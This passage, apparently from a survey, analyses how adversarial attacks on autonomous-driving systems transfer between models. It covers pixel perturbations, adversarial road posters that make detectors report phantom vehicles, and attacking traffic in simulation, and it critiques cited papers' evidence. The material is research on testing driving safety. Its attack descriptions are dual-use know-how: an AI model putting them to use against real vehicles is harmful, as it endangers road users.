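The transfer gains are 0.20 for both borrowed perturbations on GTRS-Aug, and 0.27 and 0.09 on GTRS-Dense. These are close to most of the gains for AdvSim's traffic attacks, which is surprisingly good for changes to pixels. But the evidence is limited. All the collision rates are multiples of 1/79, so the test probably covered 79 scenes, and each borrowed perturbation in the table added only one to three collisions. The largest rise was five collisions, when the perturbation made for GTRS-Dense was used on the third target, GTRS-DP.

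The paper also lists a 100% attack success rate for perturbations made for one model and used on another, including those made for GTRS-Dense and used on two related models. The measure counts any drop in the driving score as a success, however small, so a 100% rate doesn't mean the attacks transferred perfectly. In another of the paper's experiments, a patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug on one drive, though the collision rate didn't change.

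Random noise of equal strength would have been a useful control in the transfer test. Without it, the few extra collisions could come either from weaknesses the planners share or from a general sensitivity to disturbed images.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to the backbone, the preprocessing and the module that converts camera features into a top-down map, all of which the GTRS planners share. This fits the formula, since planners with similar R and B differ mainly in s. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of the three, because the GTRS planners share all of them and DiffusionDrive shares none.

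An older experiment suggests that a shared design isn't enough. In *UniAda*, which first appeared in a journal in 2024, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked two networks, CILR and CILRS, that turn camera images into steering and acceleration. CILR uses a ResNet backbone, and CILRS is the same design with an extra output that predicts the car's speed. Each learned from 10 hours of expert driving in the CARLA simulator.

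For each of seven simulated videos, the researchers made a single perturbation that applies to every frame. Perturbations made for CILRS shifted its steering by 29° on average, and those made for CILR shifted its steering by 26°. When the researchers ran the CILRS perturbations on CILR, their method mostly did better than two competitors, but they describe the transfer of all three as weak. They show the errors only in a chart, so the exact transfer gain can't be compared with the GTRS results. The test used recorded frames, so it measured changes in the steering command, not crashes.

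Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the attack's dependence on the internal structure of the model it targets. But CILR and CILRS have nearly the same structure, so their weights probably matter too. Two networks with the same design can reach different weights in training, and the gradient depends on those weights. If the weights do matter, an outside tester who trains a new network from a company's published design may still get a poor surrogate for pixel-level attacks.

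### The two papers behind the conjecture

Both papers that Ding and colleagues cite for their conjecture are about attacks on image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph, and neither involves a driving system.

The group-level citation is to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, where the groups are small squares of pixels. An ordinary attack spreads faint changes over nearly the whole image. Their method, StrAttack, concentrates the changes in a few squares by adding a penalty to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

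penalty = ‖δ in square 1‖ + ‖δ in square 2‖ + …

Each term is the length of the change within one square, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing two pixels by 1 each gives a total of √2, or about 1.4, if they lie in the same square, but 2 if they lie in different ones. The attacker can therefore keep the total lower by leaving most squares untouched. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, StrAttack changed about 52,000 colour values in an average case, compared with about 263,000 for C&W, a standard attack. StrAttack was designed to make attacks easier to interpret, because the remaining changes tend to fall on meaningful parts of the picture, such as the head of a goose.

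To measure transfer, Xu, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 altered images against the network Inception V3, each meant to produce a particular wrong label, and tested them on six other networks. An image counted as a success if the intended wrong label was among the new network's top five predictions. The table gives the percentage of successes and includes IFGSM, a repeated gradient attack, as a second comparison.

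| Target network | IFGSM | C&W | StrAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception V2 | 27 | 25 | 28 |
| Inception V4 | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| ResNet 50 | 27 | 23 | 25 |
| ResNet 152 | 19 | 23 | 25 |
| DenseNet 121 | 16 | 15 | 26 |
| DenseNet 161 | 19 | 15 | 25 |

StrAttack's average success rate on new networks is 26%, compared with 22% for IFGSM and 21% for C&W. Most of its advantage comes from the two DenseNets. On the other four networks the differences are a few points at most, and IFGSM does better on ResNet 50. StrAttack's lead over C&W may also be partly due to larger changes, which were about 1.6 times as large overall in the paper's main ImageNet experiment. Grouping pixels may therefore help a little, but about three-quarters of the attacks still failed on a new network.

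For semantic-level generation, Ding and colleagues cite the paper by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, whose method, stAdv, moves pixels without changing their colours. It gives each pixel in the new image a small displacement that points to a place in the original, then blends the four original pixels nearest that place to get the colour. A penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently keeps the warp smooth. When people saw a warped image beside its original, they picked the warped one as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

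The warp still follows one network's gradient, because the attacker uses the same pixel gradient g to calculate how the loss depends on the displacements. Restricting the changes to smooth warps might leave only those that many networks are sensitive to, but this would need to be tested, and the paper does not test transfer between network designs.

The closest Xiao and colleagues come to testing transfer is an experiment with defences. They tried the altered images on versions of the attacked networks that had been trained on adversarial images to resist them. Warped images fooled these hardened versions 28% to 50% of the time, while two ordinary pixel attacks succeeded less than 23% of the time. This is a kind of transfer, from a network to a hardened copy of the same design. But the hardening used only changes to pixel values, so the result may only show that the defence didn't cover warps.

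Calling a warp semantic is also questionable, because the picture still shows the same objects in the same arrangement and no road user has done anything different. One of the two cited papers found a small improvement in transfer between photo classifiers, and the other didn't measure transfer.

### Image attacks that work on several models

A pixel-level attack works much better on the model it targets, but it can also work on others. Ding and colleagues claim that it works only on its target, which is wrong if taken literally. In the transfer test in the StrAttack paper, which they cite, the two ordinary attacks produced the intended label on other networks 15% to 27% of the time. A random label would land among the top five of ImageNet's 1,000 categories about 0.5% of the time.

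A recent attack on driving perception seems to transfer more widely. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues designed posters that lie flat on the road and cause a camera-based detector to report a vehicle that isn't there. The posters look like road surface, so human drivers may not notice them. The paper says the method, AdvRoad, "generalizes well to different detectors", and reports successful attacks on six.

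However, Wang, He and colleagues fitted the posters to each detector using that detector's own loss, which is regeneration. Their outdoor test with printed posters was also regeneration, because they first trained a detector for their own camera and then made posters for it.

Their control conditions are more informative about transfer. They also placed random patterns on the road, and ordinary photographs of vehicles not fitted to any detector. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the detector reported an object within two metres of the poster's centre. The names in brackets are the backbones.

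| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Vehicle photo | Fitted poster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVDet (ResNet50) | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 |
| BEVDet (Swin) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 |
| BEVDet4D (ResNet50) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| BEVDet4D (Swin) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| BEVFormer (ResNet50) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 |
| BEVFormer (Swin) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 |

The photographs fooled all six detectors to some extent. Dividing the rise they caused by the rise from the fitted posters gives a ratio similar to transfer gain. This ratio was lowest for BEVFormer with ResNet50, at 0.11, and highest for BEVDet4D with ResNet50, at 0.92. For the other four detectors it was between 0.4 and 0.6, well above the gains between the GTRS planners. The random patterns had little effect, so the detectors weren't just reacting to anything unusual on the road.

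The fitted posters were limited by having to look like road. An earlier method without that restriction reached 91% on BEVDet with ResNet50, and compared with that result, the photograph's ratio falls from 0.47 to 0.32. Still, the photograph had its effect without any gradient-based optimisation. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that a flat picture still contains visual cues that a detector recognises as a vehicle. Every vehicle detector has to respond to such cues, whatever its weights, which would explain why the photograph works on all six.

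Fitting a poster helps most when the fit is very specific. AdvRoad first trains a generator to produce posters for one detector, then adjusts each poster to the scene. On BEVDet with ResNet50, the posters succeeded 63% of the time with the second step and 23% without it, while the plain photograph succeeded 30% of the time. The main experiments don't test posters made for one detector on the others, so it is unknown how much of the fitted posters' advantage would transfer.

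## Why traffic aimed at one car misses another

Most of AdvSim's traffic attacks, which move other vehicles, lost about three-quarters or more of their effect on a new planner. The argument about gradients doesn't apply directly to these attacks, because a car that swerves into the lane is an obstacle for every driving system, whatever its network's weights. The usual explanation is behavioural mismatch: the second car drives differently, so the attack reaches it at the wrong moment or in a situation it can handle.

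This is the reasoning behind the case that Ding and colleagues imagine, where a vehicle trained to hit one car meets another on a different route and most likely poses no danger to it. The argument has four steps:

1. The search fits the attack to the source. It favours whatever brings the attacking vehicle to the place where the source will be, at a moment when the source can't cope.
2. The target drives differently. It may choose another route, speed or following distance, or brake sooner.
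3. The attacker and the target therefore meet in a different way, or not at all.
4. The target may then avoid the failure.

The first step of the argument follows from how the search works, but the others hold to varying degrees. Two cars that differ by a tenth of a second may have the same crash, and a changed encounter can be more dangerous than the original. The argument therefore shows that transfer can fail, but not how often. The failure rate depends on how much error an attack tolerates, which is easy to calculate for a simple cut-in.

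### How much error a cut-in tolerates

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) when a slower car moves over in front of it. The gap between them closes at speed v. During the ego vehicle's reaction time r, the gap shrinks by v × r. The ego vehicle then brakes at rate b, and the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2b) before the two speeds match. If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle doesn't swerve, it avoids a crash only when the gap at the cut-in is at least

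v r + v²/(2b)

A tester searches for traffic that makes car Y crash, and finds that Y crashes when another car cuts in 15 m ahead. The tester then replays the other car's path against two more cars, X and Z. Car X reacts faster and brakes harder than Y. Car Z has the same reactions and brakes as Y, but drove 2 m/s more slowly for the five seconds before the cut-in. The other car therefore cuts in 25 m ahead of Z instead of 15 m, and the gap closes at 8 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

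| Car | Reaction time | Braking | Closing speed | Gap at the cut-in | Gap needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y (source) | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s | 15 m | 18.3 m | Crash |
| X | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s | 15 m | 11.25 m | No crash |
| Z | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s | 25 m | 13.3 m | No crash |

X meets the exact situation the search found and handles it better than Y did. Z is no better than Y at emergency braking but avoids the crash because it is somewhere else. A tester who records only "no crash" can't tell these cases apart.

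The attack on Y would fail against an identical car that arrived slightly later. Y needed 18.3 m and had 15 m, so a car more than 3.3 m further back, a delay of 0.2 seconds at 60 km/h, would have stopped in time. An identical car that arrives early meets a smaller gap and still crashes, unless it is so far ahead that the other car merges behind it. If both cars are 5 m long, that takes a lead of 25 m, or 1.5 seconds.

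A more severe attack leaves more margin for error. A search against X would have to find a gap below 11.25 m. A gap of 11 m, for example, would also make Y crash, because it is 7.3 m shorter than Y needs. This is one way attacks on a capable system could transfer better than attacks on a weak one, as they did in the AdvSim matrix. But Z would still avoid a crash, because it would have a gap of 21 m and needs only 13.3 m. Even if the other car cut in 5 m ahead of Y, too close for any of these cars to brake in time, Z would have 15 m and would stop.

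### Arriving early

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured the effect of timing with real planners. They add a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to recorded traffic, hidden at first behind other vehicles or roadside areas. They schedule when the added road user becomes visible and when it would touch a reference car that follows the recorded route without reacting. The time between the two is the reaction window. They then replace the reference car with one driven by the planner under test. A moving cyclist keeps to its original schedule, so it heads for the place where the reference car would have been.

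The experiments used windows of one, two and three seconds. A longer window gives a planner more warning. For PDM-Closed, which chooses among several proposed paths, the collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% with the one-second window to 5.5% with the three-second window. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often when the window was longer. In 29 situations, it avoided the cyclist when it had one second of warning but hit the cyclist when it had three.

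The likely reason is that LatentDriver was early. In the one-second version of those 29 situations, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car when the cyclist came into view, so it could pass before the cyclist arrived. In the 104 situations where it collided with both windows, its lead was only 0.15 seconds. The cyclist also rides more slowly when the window is longer, which probably explains why the same lead stopped helping. A second before reaching the crossing point, a cyclist riding at 6 m/s is still 6 m away, but one riding at 2 m/s is only 2 m away and may already be in the car's path. In at least half of the 29 situations, LatentDriver didn't brake in the three-second version.

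The window and the cyclist's speed change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, a tester who ran only the one-second version would have concluded that LatentDriver avoided 29 cyclists, when it had probably just outrun them.

A car that can change its path is harder to hit than one that can't. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares several attack methods on three kinds of ego vehicle. One method, CAT, caused a crash in 90.1% of scenes when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. The rate was 43.1% for a car that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, and 36.8% for a PPO agent. Without an attack, the IDM car and the PPO agent crashed in 19.0% and 16.8% of scenes. These figures don't isolate transfer, because a car that can react would be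 harder to hit even with an attack fitted to it. Another method, GOOSE, left the PPO agent with a crash rate of 13.9%, slightly lower than with no attack. As with the similar drops in the AdvSim matrix, this could be chance.

### Responding differently

Two cars that meet the same danger at the same moment may still respond differently, as X and Y do in the cut-in example. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* includes a test in which the vehicle ahead brakes and the ego vehicle has to brake too. On the same set of scenarios, Flow Planner failed 58% of the time and Diffusion Planner 15%. With the generator's default setting, the rates were 9% and 2%. The non-default setting therefore added 49 percentage points to Flow Planner's failure rate and about 12 to Diffusion Planner's.

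Planners can also crash in the same scenario for different reasons. Ma and colleagues ran 61 pedestrian tests in which the only safe manoeuvre they had found required seeing the pedestrian earlier than the scene allowed. When they made the obstacles hiding the pedestrian transparent, the collision rate of a planner based on IDM fell from 100% to 7.2%, but LatentDriver's stayed at 73.9%. They suggest that LatentDriver considers only objects within a fixed area around the car, which may leave out a pedestrian in plain view. If so, hiding the pedestrian is an effective attack on the IDM-based planner but makes no difference to LatentDriver.

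Planners can differ in this way even when they crash equally often. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes separate searches against an IDM car and a rule-based planner that follows mapped lanes. Both crashed in 51.4% of runs. The lane-following planner had side impacts in 42.9% of runs, while the IDM car had front, side and rear impacts in about 25% each (a run can count in more than one category). The researchers attribute the side impacts to the planner's rigid lane-keeping, which an aggressive cut-in can exploit. The percentages fit a test of only 35 runs, which would mean a difference of about six side impacts. This isn't a transfer test, because the search started afresh for each planner, but it suggests that cut-ins generated for the lane-following planner would miss much of what makes the IDM car crash.

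### Three versions of one lane-change system

Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) tested the argument in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*. They searched for the worst scenario for each of three versions of a driving system, then ran each scenario on all three versions.

The system changes lanes on a motorway. It predicts where the other cars will be and plans a path that stays a set time behind the car it is following. Version A uses a time gap of 0.5 seconds. Version B uses 1.2 seconds, which at 90 km/h increases the planned distance from 12.5 m to 30 m. Version C is the same as B except for a gentler speed controller, so the car takes longer to reach its planned speed. A manufacturer might choose this controller for passenger comfort.

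In the test, the ego vehicle has to move into the next lane behind one other car. The logical scenario has five parameters: the ego vehicle's speed, the moment it receives the order to change lanes, and the other car's starting position, starting time and speed. Both speeds range from 80 to 130 km/h. For each version, a genetic algorithm ran 20 rounds of 20 concrete scenarios, or 400 simulations, in CarMaker, a commercial simulator with detailed vehicle physics. It looked for the smallest safety margin:

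margin = the lowest value of (actual distance − required safety distance) during the lane change

The required distance comes from a mathematical version of the Vienna Convention on road traffic. A negative margin means the ego vehicle came too close, but not necessarily that it crashed. The algorithm gave the worst possible score to runs in which the ego vehicle never changed lanes. Hauer and colleagues repeated the experiments several times to rule out results that were due to chance in the search.

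The table gives the margins in metres. Bold figures are for scenarios run on the version they were generated against.

| Scenario generated against | Version A | Version B | Version C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | **−14.0** | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Version B | 2.6 | **2.8** | −3.0 |
| Version C | 20.2 | 20.5 | **−4.2** |

Version A has the most serious fault, a 14.0 m violation, and only the scenario made for it reveals the fault. A tester who ran only the scenarios made for B and C would have passed A, in one case by a margin of 20 m.

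The table also contains evidence of transfer, which Hauer and colleagues emphasise less. Version C broke the safety distance in all three scenarios, and the two made for other versions produced over 70% of the violation that its own did. Four tests ran a version with a known fault in a scenario made for another version, and two of them exposed the fault.

Version B kept its distance throughout. Suppose a manufacturer had found the fault in A, lengthened the time gap to fix it, and rerun the old scenario to check the fix. The new version would have passed with a margin of 5.6 m, twice the margin in the worst scenario the new search found. The old test would have correctly shown that the fix worked in that situation, but overstated how much room was left.

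The scenario made for B transfers to C, but the one made for C does not transfer to B. This may be because B and C plan in the same way, but C follows its plan less closely. In the scenario made for B, the planner has only 2.8 m to spare, so poor tracking is enough to cause a violation. The scenario made for C depends on C's slow controller. A and B slow down promptly in it and are left with about 20 m.

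This counterexample uses one manoeuvre, three versions that the researchers built themselves and the single worst scenario for each. It proves that reusing a test can miss a large fault, but not how often that happens. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that reuse is sometimes justified, for example when an engineer knows that an update hasn't changed how the car drives. They didn't test systems from different manufacturers, but they plausibly expect these to differ more than the three versions do, and reuse to work even less well between them.

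Hauer and colleagues also chose a manoeuvre that favours reuse. In the example that opens their paper, the ego vehicle moves into a gap between two cars and ends up too close to one of them. After an update, the planner judges the gap too narrow and stays in its lane. The old scenario can then no longer test how much distance the car keeps during a lane change, and the updated system may still come too close in some other gap. Hauer and colleagues left out the second car to avoid this problem. They advise regenerating scenarios for each new system by searching the same logical scenario again.

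### An attacker trained on one car and tested on two

Some evidence suggests that an attack trained on one car can also work on another. The MAD-ARL framework, from Sharif and Marijan's *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021), places an attacker and two victim cars at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. The victims are PPO agents that drive from small camera images. They first trained for 610 episodes without an attacker. Sharif and Marijan then froze the victims' weights, trained the attacker against one of them for 101 episodes, and used it on both.

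They built two attackers, one rewarded mainly for collisions and the other for driving off the road. The table gives each victim's error rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 test episodes.

| Error | Victim | No attacker | Collision attacker | Off-road attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision with a vehicle | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
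| Leaving the road or lane | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Leaving the road or lane | 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

An attacker trained against either victim also made the other drive much worse. Sharif and Marijan conclude that such an attacker can test more than one driving policy.

The design of the test weakens that conclusion. Both victims were on the road together and collided with each other as well as with the attacker. If the attacker forced the first victim into the second, both would register a collision even though the attack had worked on only one. Running each victim alone with the attacker would have shown whether the attack worked on both. The comparison runs also had no attacker in the scene, so they can't rule out that an ordinary third car turning at the junction would have confused two agents that had practised without one.

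The more successful attacker's reward had terms for its own progress, speed and off-road driving but none for anything the victim did, so it wasn't aimed at the victim in the usual sense. Behavioural mismatch disrupts attacks that depend on where the source car will be, so an attack that doesn't depend on this should be nearly as effective against a second car. The collision attacker is a better test of the argument, and it had a much smaller effect on both victims.

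The victims also had the same network design, reward function and training, though they approached the junction from different directions. Sharif and Marijan leave comparing different training algorithms to future work.

### When two cars are alike enough

Two cars that share a design may not fail in the same scenario. Versions A and B of the lane-change system differ in only one number, but their margins in the scenario made for A differ by almost 20 m. The cut-in example suggests comparing the cars' behavior rather than their design, specifically where each car is when the attack begins, how fast it is going, and how it responds.

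A tester could check the first two before trying any attack by running both cars through the unmodified scene and comparing when they reach the point of conflict. If the target arrives within the attack's timing tolerance, a replay is a fair test of its response. Otherwise, passing is weak evidence that it is safe. For the cut-in aimed at Y, the limit for a late arrival was 0.2 seconds, and the arrival times of two unrelated planners could easily differ by more than that after several seconds of driving.

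An attacker that reacts can tolerate much larger differences. Xiao and colleagues built their attacker to follow the ego vehicle, and it produced a nearly constant share of avoidable collisions when they changed the planner. At every simulation step, their program scores the surrounding vehicles by position and speed relative to the ego vehicle. If another vehicle remains better placed than the current attacker for several steps in a row, it takes over the attack. This happened in 12% to 16% of runs. The attacker also bases its movements on the ego vehicle's recent path.

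But the planners in that experiment were fairly similar. The first replacement was a simplified version of the original, and the second, CTG, had a different architecture but was also a diffusion model. The result therefore can't separate the benefit of a reacting attacker from the effect of the planners' similarity. *CrashDojo (2026)* tests a more varied set of five planners. Its method fixes which vehicle attacks, what manoeuvre it makes and when, but adapts the vehicle's movement to the ego vehicle's response. In three of the four groups of tests, the chosen attacker made contact with the ego vehicle at least as often as under a competing method, SAFE-SIM.

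An attacker that reacts to the car's movements corrects for its position, but not for how well it responds. In the cut-in example, such an attacker could wait until Z was 15 m behind before moving over. Z would still be closing at only 8 m/s and would need 13.3 m to avoid a crash, so it would stop in time. X would too, since it needs only 11.25 m. To make either car crash, the attacker would have to cut in closer than it needed to against Y.

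## Group-level attacks: many attackers or many victims

Attacks fitted to one car's timing and braking often fail against another, and Ding and colleagues suggest group-level attacks as one remedy. In a driving test, "group" can mean several attackers or several victims, rather than the groups of pixels in StrAttack. In a many-attacker test, several vehicles attack one car. In a many-victim test, the tester searches for one scenario that endangers several cars, and runs it separately with each.

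Adding attackers makes the scenario x more complicated, but the formula still contains a single driving system F. Adding victims replaces F with a list of systems, F₁ to F_N. Only the many-victim search gives a scenario a higher score when it works on more than one car, so only this search aims directly at transfer. The number of attackers doesn't affect this, since a tester can optimise one attacking vehicle against ten driving systems or ten attacking vehicles against one.

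### Several vehicles against one car

Extra attackers could help or hurt transfer. A single attacker usually leaves the victim a way to escape, such as braking or changing lanes, and different cars may choose different escapes. More attackers can block more of them. But an attack that needs several vehicles in the right places at the right moment may fail when a new victim arrives late.

Suppose each attacker has a 50% chance of being well placed against a new car, independently of the others. If one well-placed attacker is enough, three attackers succeed 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. If all three have to be well placed, they succeed 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a car that is late for one attacker is late for all of them. This moves both figures towards 50%.

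*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) compares one, two and three attackers in simulations of a motorway, a merging lane and a roundabout. The attackers are trained by reinforcement learning to find crashes that are the ego vehicle's own fault. They gain 10 points when the ego vehicle collides with anything and lose 10.5 points for accelerating or braking too hard or for changing lanes, so they don't benefit from simply ramming the ego vehicle.

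They tested four driving policies. Value iteration (VI) and robust value iteration (RVI) calculate the best action in a simplified model of the traffic. PPO and D3QN are reinforcement-learning agents. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, averaged here over the three roads.

| Attackers | VI | RVI | PPO | D3QN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.9 | 30.8 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
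| 3 | 62.1 | 67.6 | 6.4 | 36.7 |

Across all policies and roads, the attack success rate rose from 17% with one attacker to 35% with two and 43% with three. Adding attackers didn't raise the rate in every case. On the motorway, for example, VI failed slightly less often against three attackers than against two.

Some of the attacks depend on close cooperation. In one example from the merging lane, an attacker keeps a steady distance ahead of the ego vehicle while another merges at just the right moment. The D3QN policy changes lane and hits a third vehicle slightly behind it. Liu and colleagues say a single attacker could hardly cause this, since several vehicles have to act correctly at the same time. For the same reason, the attack may not work on a car that drives differently. VI and RVI were much easier to attack, because the attackers only had to drive close to the ego vehicle in the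 neighbouring lanes. Such attacks depend little on timing, so they might transfer well.

The study can't confirm either guess, because Liu and colleagues trained attackers against each policy without trying them on the others, and they give no crash rates for traffic without attackers. Their results show that a group of attackers can be stronger than one attacker against the policy it was trained to attack, but not that its attacks transfer to other policies. The extra attackers also didn't make the victims more equally vulnerable. With three attackers, the success rate was still about ten times as high against RVI as against PPO.

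AdvSim's results with several attackers are less favourable. Wang and colleagues generated scenes against P3 by changing the paths of one to five vehicles. P3's collision rate rose from 32.0% with one attacker to 33.5% with two, then fell to 30.6% with three, 28.4% with four and 26.9% with five.

In principle, five attackers can do anything that one can, because the other four could keep to their recorded paths. The fall in crashes therefore probably comes from the search. Wang and colleagues suggest that they sampled too few paths for each vehicle, and that physically plausible combinations are harder to find when several vehicles move at once. The danger score may also have contributed, because it rewards pushing P3's plan away from the human driver's path as well as causing collisions. With five attackers instead of one, the plan's distance from that path after five seconds grew from 6.63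 m to 7.86 m and P3 predicted other vehicles' positions less accurately, even though there were fewer crashes.

This test used P3 as both source and target, so it doesn't measure transfer either. The rise from one attacker to two also amounts to only about six of the 409 scenes.

*WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulator that makes groups of attackers easier to test on many systems. It uses one neural network to drive all the attacking vehicles, and each attacker earns a reward for getting closer to the ego vehicle and for hitting it. Its benchmark tests six families of planners in recorded traffic, in traffic that imitates normal driving and in adversarial traffic, so every planner has the baseline that the 2021 study lacks. But the attackers' reward depends on one ego vehicle at a time, so an attacker gains nothing extra from a manoeuvre that would also defeat the other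 five families.

### One scenario against several cars

A many-victim search runs each candidate scenario with every driving system in a pool and combines the danger scores. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them:

average danger = (1/N) × [g(F₁(x)) + … + g(F_N(x))]

worst-case danger = the lowest of g(F₁(x)), …, g(F_N(x))

share of failures = (number of systems that fail on x) / N

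"Worst case" here means the worst case for the attacker, which is the car that copes best. Maximising the lowest score forces the search to endanger even that car. If the search maximised the highest score instead, it could concentrate on the weakest car and ignore the rest, which would be no use for transfer.

The three objectives can lead to different scenarios. In the invented example below, the danger score is the distance a car needs to stop minus the distance it has, in metres. A positive score means a crash, and a negative score means the car stops with that many metres to spare.

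| | Controller K | Controller L | Controller M | Average | Lowest | Share that crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario 1 | +12 | −1 | −5 | **+2** | −5 | 1/3 |
| Scenario 2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | **−2** | **2/3** |

The average favours Scenario 1, even though only K crashes in it, because K's shortfall is so large. The other two objectives favour Scenario 2 here, but they can disagree. If M had 6 m left over in Scenario 2 instead of 2 m, the lowest score would favour Scenario 1, while the share of crashes would still favour Scenario 2.

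Of the three, the share of failures is closest to what a tester wants from a common test set, but it is hard to search with. A scenario in which all three cars stop with a metre to spare scores the same as an empty road, so the score doesn't show when the search is getting close. The lowest score is graded, but it reflects only one car at a time. If M can stop in every scenario that the tester allows, the search may use its whole budget on M and miss scenarios in which both K and L fail. The lowest score also favours situations so severe that no car could avoid a crash.

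A simple compromise is to average the scores but cap each one, so that a bad crash counts no more than a slight one. With a cap of +1, Scenario 1 averages −1.7 and Scenario 2 still averages 0, so Scenario 2 ranks higher. The search also still gets a higher score for bringing M closer to a crash.

Whatever the objective, the tester has to run each candidate scenario once with every car in the pool. A joint search against four cars therefore takes about as many runs as four separate searches with the same number of candidates each. The separate searches produce four sets of scenarios, each fitted to one car, while the joint search produces a single set that probably affects each car less than the scenarios made for that car alone.

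### Why near-identical surrogates add little

A scenario that defeats every car in the pool may still fail against a car outside it. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, study this problem for image classifiers. They treat the surrogates as a sample from all the models that training could have produced. The attacker can maximise only the average loss over the N surrogates, L_E, but wants a high average loss over all the models, L_P. For an altered image z, they define

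transferability error = L_P(z*) − L_P(z)

where z* is the altered image that would raise L_P the most within the permitted size of change. The error is zero if the attacker has found the best possible image for the whole population of models. It is never more than twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E.

This is a form of overfitting in which the attack is fitted and the victim models are the examples. A model trained on too few examples picks up their peculiarities and does badly on new ones. An attack on a single victim has the same problem because it is fitted to only one example.

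For squared loss, Yao and colleagues split the error into three parts:

transferability error = L_P(z*) − (f̄ − y)² − Var(f)

The correct label is y, f is a model's output for the altered image, and f̄ is the average output over all models. The term (f̄ − y)², called vulnerability, measures how wrong the models are on average. Var(f), called diversity, is the variance of their outputs. The split holds because the average of squared numbers equals the square of the numbers' average plus their variance. Both terms reduce the error, so Yao and colleagues recommend surrogates that are strong and diverse.

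To see what the diversity term does, suppose the correct label is +1 and a negative output counts as a mistake. On one altered image, three models all output −1. Each has a squared loss of 4, so the average is 4, all of it from vulnerability. On another image, they output −3, −1 and +1. The losses are 16, 4 and 0, for an average of 6.7, of which 4 is vulnerability and 2.7 is diversity. By this measure the second image transfers better, but it fools only two of the three models. The average loss has the same flaw as the average number of metres in the driving example, because one very large failure can make up for a success elsewhere.

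So the split doesn't fully explain why a varied pool should help. Yao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error, which is more useful here. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of surrogates grows, but it increases with the statistical dependence between them. A standard formula gives a feel for the effect. When N equally variable quantities have correlation ρ with each other, the variance of their average, as a fraction of the variance of one, is

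ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

For ten surrogates, this is 0.28 when the correlation is 0.2 and 0.91 when it is 0.9. In the second case, the ten near-copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent surrogates.

Near-copies can even cancel the benefit of a varied pool. Take models A, B and C from the two-pixel example, with gradients (2, 2), (2, −2) and (3, −1). An attack on A alone brightens both pixels by 0.1, which doesn't change B's loss. The average gradient of A and B is (2, 0), so a joint attack brightens only the first pixel. This raises the loss by 0.2 for both A and B. It also raises the loss by 0.3 for C, which wasn't in the pool, while the attack on A alone raises C's loss by only 0.2. Now add a copy of A to the pool. A's gradient counts twice in the average, which becomes (2, 0.67), so the joint attack brightens both pixels again and no longer raises B's loss.

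Yao and colleagues tested their theory on images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, using 54 small classifiers as surrogates. They trained one for each combination of six network designs, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The target was a larger network, ResNet-18. The attack's success rate against it rose as they added surrogates, up to 18.

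Diversity contributed little to the loss in these experiments. Over the steps of an attack, the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. In the tests that added surrogates on the everyday-object images, the variance was about a hundred times smaller than vulnerability and sometimes fell while the success rate rose.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from that of their type. The researchers added simple fully connected networks first, then convolutional networks. The target, ResNet-18, is also convolutional, so the later additions made the pool more like it as well as larger and more varied.

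The biggest obstacle to applying the main bound to driving is its assumption that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution of models, though Yao and colleagues describe an extension to different distributions. A tester's pool may consist of open-source planners and research agents, which aren't a random sample of the systems that companies put on the road. Adding more of them reduces the risk of overfitting the attack to one agent's behavior, but not to behavior that research agents share.

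### SafeBench's selection from four agents

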